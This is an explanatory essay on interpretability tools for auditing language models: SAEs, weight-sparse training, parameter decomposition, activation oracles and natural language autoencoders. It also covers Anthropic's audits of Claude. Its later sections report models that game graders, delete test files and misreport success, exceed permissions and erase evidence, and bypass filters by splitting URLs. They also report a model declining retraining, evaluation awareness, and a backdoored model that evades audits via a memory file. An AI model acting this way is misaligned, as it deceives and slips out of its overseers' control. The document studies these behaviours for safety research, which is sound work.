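*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) looked for individual neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Across 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs. These neurons usually had clear meanings, and *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that removing such neurons significantly harmed the models' predictions.

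This low share is weak evidence against shared concepts, because two models could have all the same concepts and no matching neurons. Comparing the features in their learned dictionaries is a fairer test.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each latent in one model's dictionary with the latent in another model's dictionary whose activity was most similar. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most active tokens had nothing in common, and pairs in which one latent was the match for several others. Typically about 20% of pairs remained, compared with 7% for the closely related Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

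They then tested whether the remaining latents were arranged similarly in both models. For middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, a measure that rotates and stretches the two spaces to fit each other gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA, which compares the distances between latents directly, gave only 0.195. Some groups of concepts matched better than others. Latents for emotions were strongly similar in two Pythia models (0.83, against 0.15 for random pairs), but latents for countries in two Gemma models were not clearly more similar than chance.

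The unmatched latents don't necessarily represent concepts that one model lacks, since changing the random seed alone can change a dictionary, and the two Llama dictionaries also differed in size and design. The scores for matched latents may overstate how similar the dictionaries are as a whole, because Lan and colleagues removed pairs that lowered the scores. A developer could use the matches to suggest labels for a new dictionary, but would still have to check those labels and study the unmatched latents.

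### Good behaviour with tangled internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) challenges an assumption behind the case for convergence, that a network must organise its knowledge well to perform well. It compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Others learned to reproduce the same pictures through ordinary training.

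The networks produced nearly identical outputs from very different internal representations. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing one weight could alter a meaningful part of the picture, such as the mouth. In the conventionally trained network, changing a weight tended to distort several unrelated parts at once. Kumar and colleagues call the conventional network's structure a fractured entangled representation, because it splits one concept into disconnected pieces and mixes separate concepts together. They suggest that large models may have the same problem.

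The experiment doesn't refute the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, because they expect convergence only in models that perform many tasks, and a network that draws one picture is under little pressure to develop general concepts. It does show that correct output alone is poor evidence that a network represents concepts separately. When concepts are entangled, an auditor who edits one may change others by accident.

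### Concepts that people lack

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it could develop concepts that no human player had taught it. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts by finding directions that separated AlphaZero's activations for moves its search preferred from those for moves it rejected. They kept only the directions that another network could learn from examples and that fitted patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games.

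Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles, on which all four did better. With so few players, practice or luck may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that people can learn at least some concepts that a superhuman system discovered on its own.

The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people, because the researchers kept only the teachable ones. The grandmasters also learned from moves, without needing a name for each concept. A safety auditor would have a harder task, because a chess engine can check whether a player has understood an idea, but no similar check exists for an unfamiliar concept in a model's plans.

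### Legibility and capability

Chris Olah has conjectured that legibility falls, rises and then falls again as models become more capable. Evan Hubinger described the idea in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*:

1. Very simple models are easy to read. In a linear regression, each coefficient is the effect of one input.
2. Somewhat larger models lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they use confused approximations.
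3. More capable models can represent those concepts fully, and become clearer.
4. Beyond roughly human level, the concepts are still crisp but increasingly alien to people.

Olah's evidence for the third stage was that InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. Hubinger suspected that the final decline in interpretability depends on who is interpreting the model, and that a human overseer with AI assistance might avoid it.

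Later studies have tested only parts of this curve, with mixed results. The LLaMA-2 results fit the third stage, since the truth direction became more general with size. By contrast, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) tested how well people could predict what activates individual units in nine vision models, and found that none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). But the study measured single units, and a model could have clear directions even if its units were hard to interpret.

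The AlphaZero study provides some evidence about the fourth stage. AlphaZero is far better at chess than any person, yet grandmasters could learn some of its unfamiliar concepts. If Olah is right, auditors should expect to find alien concepts first in the fields where models most exceed people.

### The cost of larger dictionaries

Even if a larger model's concepts are clear, there may be too many to catalogue. Each latent adds two vectors as long as the activation, so a set of dictionaries for every layer grows in proportion to

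latents per layer × width × number of layers,

where width is the number of dimensions in an activation. A transformer's weights grow roughly as width² × number of layers. The dictionaries outgrow the model if the number of features per layer grows faster than its width.

For example, doubling both a model's width and its number of layers multiplies its weights by about eight. The table shows how the dictionaries change if the number of latents grows in proportion to the number of features.

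| Features per layer grow in proportion to | Features per layer | Total size of dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 2 times | 8 times |
| Width squared | 4 times | 16 times |
| Total weights | 8 times | 32 times |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Superposition allows many more features than dimensions, so width alone doesn't rule out the lower rows. Growth much beyond the last row is unlikely, because a model has to store information about every feature in its weights. OpenAI found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. This suggests that the number of features does grow, but reconstruction error doesn't measure how many concepts a model has.

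Rare concepts add to the compute needed. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, covering concepts half as common takes about twice as many latents. It also takes about twice as much text for each concept to appear as often in training, so a standard SAE would need roughly four times the training compute. For known dangers, a developer could reduce this compute by choosing relevant text, or avoid most of it by using probes, because the number of probes needed doesn't depend on how many features the model has.

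## Methods that build legibility in or do without it

The tools described so far search an already trained network's activations for concepts. Developers could instead train networks that are easier to read, or have a language model describe activations without using a dictionary.

### Networks with fewer connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) describes transformers trained so that most weights are zero and each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. This training discourages spreading a concept over many neurons, because doing so uses up scarce weights.

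The models learned to predict Python code. To measure legibility, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well when they froze everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit severely harmed performance on its task, so the model did depend on it.

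The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. The model works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

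Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the best models, and found it hard to keep them legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

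An auditor needs to understand the model that people use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important topics, such as deception, to support safety cases. But a bridged model only approximates the ordinary one, so it can leave things out, as a dictionary can.

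### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition splits up an existing network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the idea, but Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, judged that first method impractical because it was expensive and sensitive to its settings. After improving it, the group applied it to a complete language model with 67 million parameters, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

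W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. Δ is whatever the parts leave out. A second network estimates how much the model needs each part at each token. Training minimizes the number of needed parts while keeping the model's output nearly the same when any combination of the other parts is removed.

Testing combinations of removals matters because the effects of two parts can cancel out. If one part raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged. Removing only one changes it, so the model's output depends on both. The method searches for the removals that do the most damage and trains against them.

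The finished decomposition had about 10,000 working parts, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. With all the parts in place, the rebuilt model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the needed parts, it did as well as the original had after 8–12%. The decomposition also failed under a longer search for damaging removals, as the divergence between the rebuilt model's predictions and the original's rose from 0.8 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. Some of the supposedly unneeded parts must therefore matter in combination.

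Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete robustness to such searches may not be desirable. In a post introducing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they call the approach "more-or-less ready" for use at scale. It may be ready for studying how a model does something, but an auditor trying to rule out a behaviour needs to know that the ignored parts don't matter.

Parameter decomposition doesn't require a concept to be a single direction, because several parts can together form one mechanism. It might also help answer Smith's objection about tacit dispositions, because the weights must contain whatever produces a behaviour, even if no activation represents it. The method still assumes that the model needs only a few parts at a time.

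### Rewarding legibility directly

A developer could also reward legibility during training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes training the model so that its activations can be decoded, and measures how much worse this makes the model at predicting text.

The main objection is that training on a tool's readings can make the tool unreliable. Suppose training rewards a model whenever a probe correctly reads its next action. The model could learn to store one copy of the action where the probe reads and use another copy to act. The copies would agree during training, but nothing would ensure they agree in new situations. Researchers could use steering to check whether the copy the probe reads affects behaviour.

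The danger is greater if training penalises a particular reading, such as "deception", so Grosse's sketch forbids this for the features its monitor uses. Limiting the number of weights seems safer because it doesn't reward or punish the model for representing any particular concept.

### Asking a model about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in plain words. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. The researchers write a question with placeholder tokens in front of it. At each placeholder, they add an activation v to the oracle's own early activation h, after rescaling v to the same length:

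h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle learns from about a million questions with known answers. Some are about the instructions a model received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others require the oracle to give the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end processor.

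Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to keep secrets, although the oracles had been trained on activations only from the original models. When the secret was a word that the model hinted at but never wrote, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For secret instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

An oracle might succeed by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that. To rule this out, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and then gave them only a person's name. The oracles named facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Without oracle training, the open models did so about 5% of the time. The scores may be low partly because the fine-tuned models had learned the facts poorly,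 since they did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about them.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and rarely express uncertainty, because nobody trained them to. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to improve them with better conversational data and activations from several layers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so a negative answer is also weak evidence.

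Training an oracle on known answers also raises the diamond-in-the-vault problem again, because the oracle may learn what the people who wrote the labels believe.

### Describing activations without known answers

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need known answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody can check a description of an activation directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. The company therefore judges a description by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give the details:

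1. An activation verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, turns an activation h into a short text.
2. An activation reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer under study, turns the text back into an activation ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖². The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and earns more when the error is smaller.

Both copies first learn from summaries that another Claude model wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Without this step, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. After this step alone, the reconstructor explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. The variance still unexplained is about as large as that left by the big dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

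Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without being true of it. If a verbalizer wrote "an angry king" for every text about tax law and for nothing else, the reconstructor would learn the connection and rebuild the activation well, even though the description was false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts an early result by Chalnev that shows the difference. Descriptions from a similar system picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

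Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. These changes hardly worsened reconstruction, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

They also tested whether the descriptions match something the model uses. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme, the verbalizer mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made related changes, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model then ended its line in "mouse" or "house". Replacing the original activation with the rebuilt one had no such effect. The description therefore matched the model's plan, but only roughly.

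### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalizers make false claims about the text at a "substantial" rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details. For example, a verbalizer given a passage on Korean historical records named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that invented claims increase during training in three families of open models, and proposes a different training signal to limit this.

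Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee more useful descriptions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps. Scores on all tests improved during the first 100 steps. Some then fell, including one for identifying when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. A verbalizer has limited space, and details that help an auditor may do little to help rebuild the activation.

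Bazzani and Mossing also used a language model as a judge to reward true claims in the descriptions and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, but doing it only briefly at the end made them substantially more accurate. However, the judge could check only claims about the text and what might follow it, and did not score claims about the model's inner state. Auditors care most about those claims, and the improvement may not extend to them.

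Anthropic warns in the Claude Mythos Preview system card that verbalizer outputs may contain invented details. Anthropic treats a concept as present when it appears in those outputs consistently, especially across several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that repeated claims about the text were more likely to be true. If errors were independent, a false claim with a 10% chance of appearing at each of ten tokens would appear at five or more of them only about once in 600 cases. But the same verbalizer is applied to neighbouring activations that contain much of the same information, so the errors are not independent and a systematic mistake could recur at every token.

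The rule can also discard real signals. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions revealed a model's secret word far more often at the start of its reply than anywhere else. An auditor who required repetition might dismiss the word, and one who sampled tokens at random might miss it. Auditors usually have to sample because a verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes covering every token impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

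### What each method still assumes

The table compares how the methods depend on the five claims. "No" means that the method can work without the claim.

| Method | Linear | Sparse | Complete | Unique | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | Encourages one concept per neuron | Built into the weights | Someone must study every relevant circuit | Uses the network's own units | Later training must keep the weights sparse |
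| Parameter decomposition | No | Few parts needed at once | The ignored parts must not matter | Parts must match real mechanisms | New decomposition after training |
| Activation oracles | No | No | Someone must ask the right question | Answers must be correct | On unfamiliar activations |
| NLAs | No | No | The description must mention what matters | Descriptions must be correct | On unfamiliar activations |

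Oracles and verbalizers could in principle read a concept encoded along a curve or in an onion representation, which a linear probe would miss. But a linear probe is simple enough that researchers can see exactly what it computes. A verbalizer is a whole language model, and might add inferences that the activation doesn't contain. It might also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that other tools can detect but the model can't describe.

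Verbalizers can still give incomplete descriptions because they learn mostly from ordinary text. As with dictionaries, training barely penalises them for leaving out a rare concept. An auditor can ask an oracle about such a concept directly, but the question may prompt a plausible guess. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider unprompted mentions stronger evidence than answers to direct questions.

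Both kinds of translator must also work on activations unlike those they learned from. The oracles' success on secret-keeping models is encouraging, but those models differed from the originals in only a few narrow ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions of Claude, though they did not study this transfer carefully. A model planning sabotage might produce much less familiar activations, and a translator could describe them fluently but wrongly. Researchers could test for this by leaving all examples of one known kind of deception out of a translator's training, then checking whether it describes that kind correctly.

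## What audits with partial legibility have found

Developers already audit models with tools that reveal only part of what a model represents. Anthropic has published the fullest record of this work. It has tested its auditors on models with planted flaws, and it reports what it finds with these tools inside new versions of Claude.

### Finding planted flaws

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the danger that Claude Mythos Preview might act against its developer's wishes. It also summarises the company's practice audits of model organisms:

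| Models | Source of the flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One version of Claude Haiku 3.5 | Fine-tuning meant to make it subtly misaligned | Human investigators found the behaviour and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with ten different quirks | Instructions in the prompt | An automated auditor found seven |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Realistic variants of Anthropic's own training | The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than normal versions |
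| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Training to undermine Anthropic, but not to conceal it | A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and cleared two sound models |
| One model that sabotages code | Training to use a memory file to evade audits | The audit missed it |

The Haiku model, which Anthropic audited in 2025, had a hidden objective, and it is the only one of these models whose flaw Anthropic worked extensively to make hard to discover. The investigators had some of the methods that Anthropic later used on Mythos Preview, and they found the objective, which shows that people with imperfect tools can find a well-hidden flaw. The audit is weaker evidence that they needed interpretability, because Anthropic's summary doesn't separate the contribution of SAEs from that of the other methods.

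The auditor caught seven of ten quirks, but a sample this small is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If one model in ten had a flaw of this kind and the auditor never raised a false alarm, a model that passed would have a 0.8% to 6.7% chance of being flawed, depending on the true catch rate.

The model that escaped detection put bugs into code only after several sessions that shared a memory file. Anthropic chose this behaviour because it would be hard to detect in an audit, but did not train the model to avoid mentioning it in unfamiliar settings. The company's monitoring detects the sabotage when it happens. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi takes the exercise as confirmation that fairly simple strategies could get a misaligned model through every evaluation, if training happened to produce them.

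Better tools for reading activations might not have helped. If the model represents its plan only after reading the memory file, no probe or latent can detect the plan in activations from other sessions. An auditor would have to find the trigger first or work out the behaviour from the weights.

### Episodes that latents brought to light

While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SAE latents to search a sample of post-training transcripts for signs of concepts such as deception, cheating on tasks and distress. It flagged a transcript if the highest activation of a latent for one of these concepts was above the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. Researchers read the most worrying of the rest.

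Exceeding the threshold is weak evidence that anything is wrong. About 1% of ordinary transcripts will exceed it for any given latent, and with 50 independent latents, about 40% would exceed at least one threshold. The sorting therefore matters as much as the choice of latents.

The search turned up several episodes. In one, a latent for "strategic manipulation" became active while the model looked through the file system for its task's grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model was told to work in a web browser but used an application launcher to run system commands instead. Latents for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active at the time.

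In a third episode, a bug in the training environment left the model without the tool it needed to delete some files, so it emptied them instead. A latent for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated as the model considered this workaround. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones.

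A careful reader could have found all three episodes without looking inside the model, because the actions are visible in the transcripts. The latents helped researchers decide which transcripts to read. Interpretability adds more when the model's text gives an innocent explanation. For example, an early version of Mythos Preview wrote code that gave it permissions it wasn't supposed to have and then erased the evidence. In a code comment, it explained the erasure as a way to keep later file comparisons clean. Latents for manipulation and concealment were active, and the activation verbalizer described the erasure as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

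In another case, Anthropic had told the model not to read database records containing the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer by accident. It submitted the figure without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error to look less suspicious. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, which suggests the search was an honest mistake, but latents for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared.

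The first half of that reading depends on inferring an absence from inactive latents. This inference is more convincing than a similar claim about a whole model, because it concerns a single moment and because the later activity shows that the tools could detect cheating in that session. Both cover-ups came from early versions of the model, and Anthropic has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

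Different tools can also give different impressions of the same moment. After a safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, the model tried to arrange for the user to add it later. Latents for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer's output described the workaround as legitimate. According to Anthropic, the latents showed that the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong. An auditor with only the latents could easily have concluded that the model knew it was misbehaving.

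For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training. An AI investigator then used a natural language autoencoder to look for places where the model's activations seemed inconsistent with its written reasoning. In one test where the model had no permission to use the internet, it wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split a web address into fragments that would get past a filter. The autoencoder's verbalizer described the fragments as a trick to bypass the filter.

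Some of these leads came from probes whose labels were unrelated to the behavior they flagged. For example, a probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model found the reference solution in a project's history and copied from it. The flag was useful as a clue because a person could then check the transcript.

Other readings are harder to check. When a simulated user asked Mythos 5 to consent to retraining, the model calmly declined and said it would not sabotage anything, but the verbalizer's output mentioned weighing sabotage. Anthropic warns that the subject of the conversation may have prompted such descriptions. The output is therefore weak evidence that the model even considered sabotage. Anthropic saw no serious resistance in the model's behaviour.

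### Correct labels, unexpected effects

Steering experiments on Mythos Preview showed that a label can accurately describe what a latent represents and still mislead an auditor about the latent's effect. In one session, the user asked the model to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials. After the user insisted that the model had done this before, it searched for the credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search.

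Strongly amplifying the latent suppressed the search, although the latent's label suggested it would make the search more likely. This was often because the model called the task unsafe and refused. Turning the latent down also reduced the search, because the option of looking in the program's memory no longer came up and the model carried on by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common, while stronger amplification made the model refuse.

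Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the unsafe act and disapproval of it. A small increase makes the idea more prominent, and a large increase triggers a refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the latent all represent unpleasant, intense emotions, which fits this explanation, although the similarity is low (0.13 for the closest three).

Testing a latent at only one strength could therefore give an auditor the wrong answer. The same problem affects the proposal to test a model by strengthening its belief that it is safe to misbehave. A model that refused under strong steering might still misbehave under weaker steering or none.

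Steering Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia made it less likely to do so. The pleasant emotions seem to have reduced the time the model spent thinking before it acted. In the blackmail scenario described earlier, "calm" had made Claude more willing to accept a modification, so an emotion that improves behaviour in one setting can make it worse in another.

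### Measuring evaluation awareness

Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview had detected it was being tested during an automated behavioural audit, in which another AI ran the model through staged scenarios. The researchers removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing. They then applied the verbalizer to the token just before each of the model's turns and checked its descriptions for references to an evaluation.

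In one audit, Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, and in most of those the model had not mentioned it. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no signs. Rates were especially high in some kinds of scenario, including threats to shut the model down, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference in how well the model behaved in those scenarios.

For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its employees' use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Seven of them (roughly 0.3%) showed awareness of being tested, so the verbalizer probably doesn't produce false references to testing in every context. But false readings could be more common in high-stakes situations, which ordinary coding rarely involves. The 83.0% figure also doesn't prove that the model was unaware in those turns, because awareness might have been present at other tokens or missing from the descriptions.

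A second method gave only limited support. Anthropic built a probe by contrasting prompts that described a situation as a test with prompts that described the same situation without calling it one. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with judgements based on the verbalizer. The two methods agreed on some clear cases. In one, a simulated user of a credit union's assistant gave subtle signs of being suicidal. Mythos Preview responded as if the user were a person in distress, but the verbalizer's output described a safety test.

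For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three measures: a set of probes, a verbalizer applied to 300 tokens per transcript, and a follow-up question asking the model how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three gave higher scores in audits than in real use, and higher scores for more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly with each other. The probes gave similar scores to real use and to audits based on real coding sessions, while the other two measures clearly distinguished them.

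The measures may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be inaccurate. Either way, an auditor who gets a test to score as realistic on one measure can't assume that the model treats it as real.

Anthropic also tried to reduce evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview by steering. Suppressing directions for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed moderately increased misbehaviour, with the largest increase in helping users with harmful requests. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the steered model still misbehaved less overall than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

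The results for Mythos 5 were less clear, perhaps because Anthropic used much weaker steering to avoid damaging the output. Only the direction for behaving differently when observed had a clear effect, increasing misbehaviour and making the model mention tests less often. Some unrelated control directions had comparable effects on misbehaviour but did not consistently reduce mentions of tests. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often noted a concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway.

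These experiments test whether the model is hiding serious misbehaviour because it thinks it is being tested. They would be strong evidence that it is not if researchers knew that steering had removed the model's awareness of being tested, but the measures give conflicting results, so nobody can be sure that it did. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose hidden misalignment of this kind.

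### A concept the dictionaries missed

The search for grader awareness illustrates why an inactive latent is poor evidence that a concept is absent. Anthropic told an early version of Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, which are small automated scripts. The model used them anyway and added a line saying it had used none. The model never mentioned a grader in its text, but the verbalizer described the line as a signal to whatever might check the work.

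In another task, Anthropic told the model not to modify test files. The model deleted one that its changes had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at roughly one token in ten, but Anthropic found no SAE latents for grader awareness. Anthropic suspected that the SAE's dictionary was too small or otherwise inadequate.

The SAEs again failed to measure grader awareness in a version of Mythos 5, although the verbalizer found it to be widespread in some coding tasks and probes gave broadly similar results. Anthropic suggests that the SAEs lack the right latents or that its way of labelling them is inadequate, possibly because grader awareness combines several simpler concepts. An auditor who relied on the SAEs might have wrongly concluded that the model had no grader awareness.

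When researchers used steering to suppress grader awareness, the model was less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, remark on its own good conduct or declare that it was following instructions. Graders also scored it lower. In real use, the model showed little grader awareness. The demonstrated effects were mostly stylistic, and Anthropic saw no severe increase in misbehaviour, but it did not directly test whether grader awareness encourages the model to exploit loopholes.

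### What the risk reports rely on

Most of these findings support claims that something is present. An absence claim based on the same tools would need more:

| Finding | What it supports | What a broader absence claim would need |
|---|---|---|
| Latents for concealment active during a cover-up | The model represented concealment in that session | Latents for every form of concealment |
| No worrying latents during the accidental search | The search was probably a mistake | Tools known to work in other settings |
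| Awareness in 7.6% of audit turns | The model sometimes recognises tests | A measure that misses very little |
| Awareness in 0.3% of internal coding turns | Awareness is uncommon in ordinary coding | Similar data from real high-stakes use |
| No severe deception after steering | Awareness of tests was probably not hiding severe deception in those scenarios | Proof that steering had removed the awareness |

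Anthropic does make an absence claim about Mythos Preview, concluding in its risk update, with moderate confidence, that the model has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk of serious harm. But interpretability plays a small part in the argument. Anthropic says it is "further reassured" by a "limited amount" of work on the internals of recent models. The update also rates the safeguards against six routes to harm, such as undermining safety research or planting weaknesses in code. It doesn't list interpretability among these safeguards, though the system card's findings contribute indirectly to the judgement that the model is unlikely to attempt such harms.

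Anthropic considers two ways it could have missed a dangerous tendency in Mythos Preview. The model could have hidden it, or the tests could have failed to trigger it. Anthropic thinks the first is unlikely because the model is poor at keeping secrets. In one test, the model had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning. When it reasoned at length, it succeeded only about 3.8% of the time, although earlier models had almost never succeeded.

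The main safeguard against the second is evidence from Anthropic's own use of the model. Employees use Mythos Preview for the kinds of task in which sabotage would matter, and the model can't dismiss this work as a test because it isn't one. This evidence covers only how they have used it so far. Anthropic's current use would not have triggered the model that sabotages code, but a new tool with a similar memory file could.

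Monitoring real use has gaps too. The monitors are language models that read text, and a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a strategy that evaded them almost every time. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to discover such strategies on its own. A technical error also exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring system in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. Anthropic doesn't know whether this helped the model control what it writes in its reasoning.

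Anthropic made a similar case for Mythos 5. It acknowledged that evaluation awareness might pose a greater risk than before, but again judged the overall risk of misalignment to be very low. It based this judgment on realistic tests, the results of steering and fine-tuning, and the lack of frequent or novel problems during internal use.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that disclosed a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). One of the three sources of catastrophic risk the report covers involves misalignment in high-stakes settings, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes how the report formalises that risk. The September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the resulting assessment. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment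 as low instead of very low, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

The change therefore came from how models had behaved rather than from a discovery about their activations. That behavior also weakens the assumption that evaluation awareness matters only because it makes models look better than they are. In some of the incidents, Claude models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation. A model that wrongly believes it is being tested may be more reckless, so an auditor needs to know both whether the model holds that belief and how it affects the model's actions.

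The argument that relies on models being poor at keeping secrets is also getting weaker. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If the trend continues, written reasoning will become less informative, and evidence from activations will become more valuable without becoming more reliable.

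### Useful tools or full understanding

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete account of a model or for measurable progress on practical problems, as Nanda's team at Google DeepMind does. Anthropic's audits of Claude show what the pragmatic approach can achieve. The company's researchers found useful leads without a complete catalogue of Claude's concepts or an account of how the verbalizer reaches its descriptions. Fable 5, the generally available form of Mythos 5, also has a probe that screens all traffic for possible cyberattacks. A language model then examines anything the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation.

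Other researchers still pursue a fuller account, through parameter decomposition or weight-sparse training. The latent for unsafe code is a good reason to do so. Steering showed that the latent could either encourage or suppress misbehaviour, but someone who understood the mechanism could predict which it would do in an untested situation.

One objection to the pragmatic approach is that researchers may pursue better task scores without understanding what produces them. This objection has some support, since the truth probes turned out to favour obedience and the nearly random dictionaries scored almost as well as ordinary ones.

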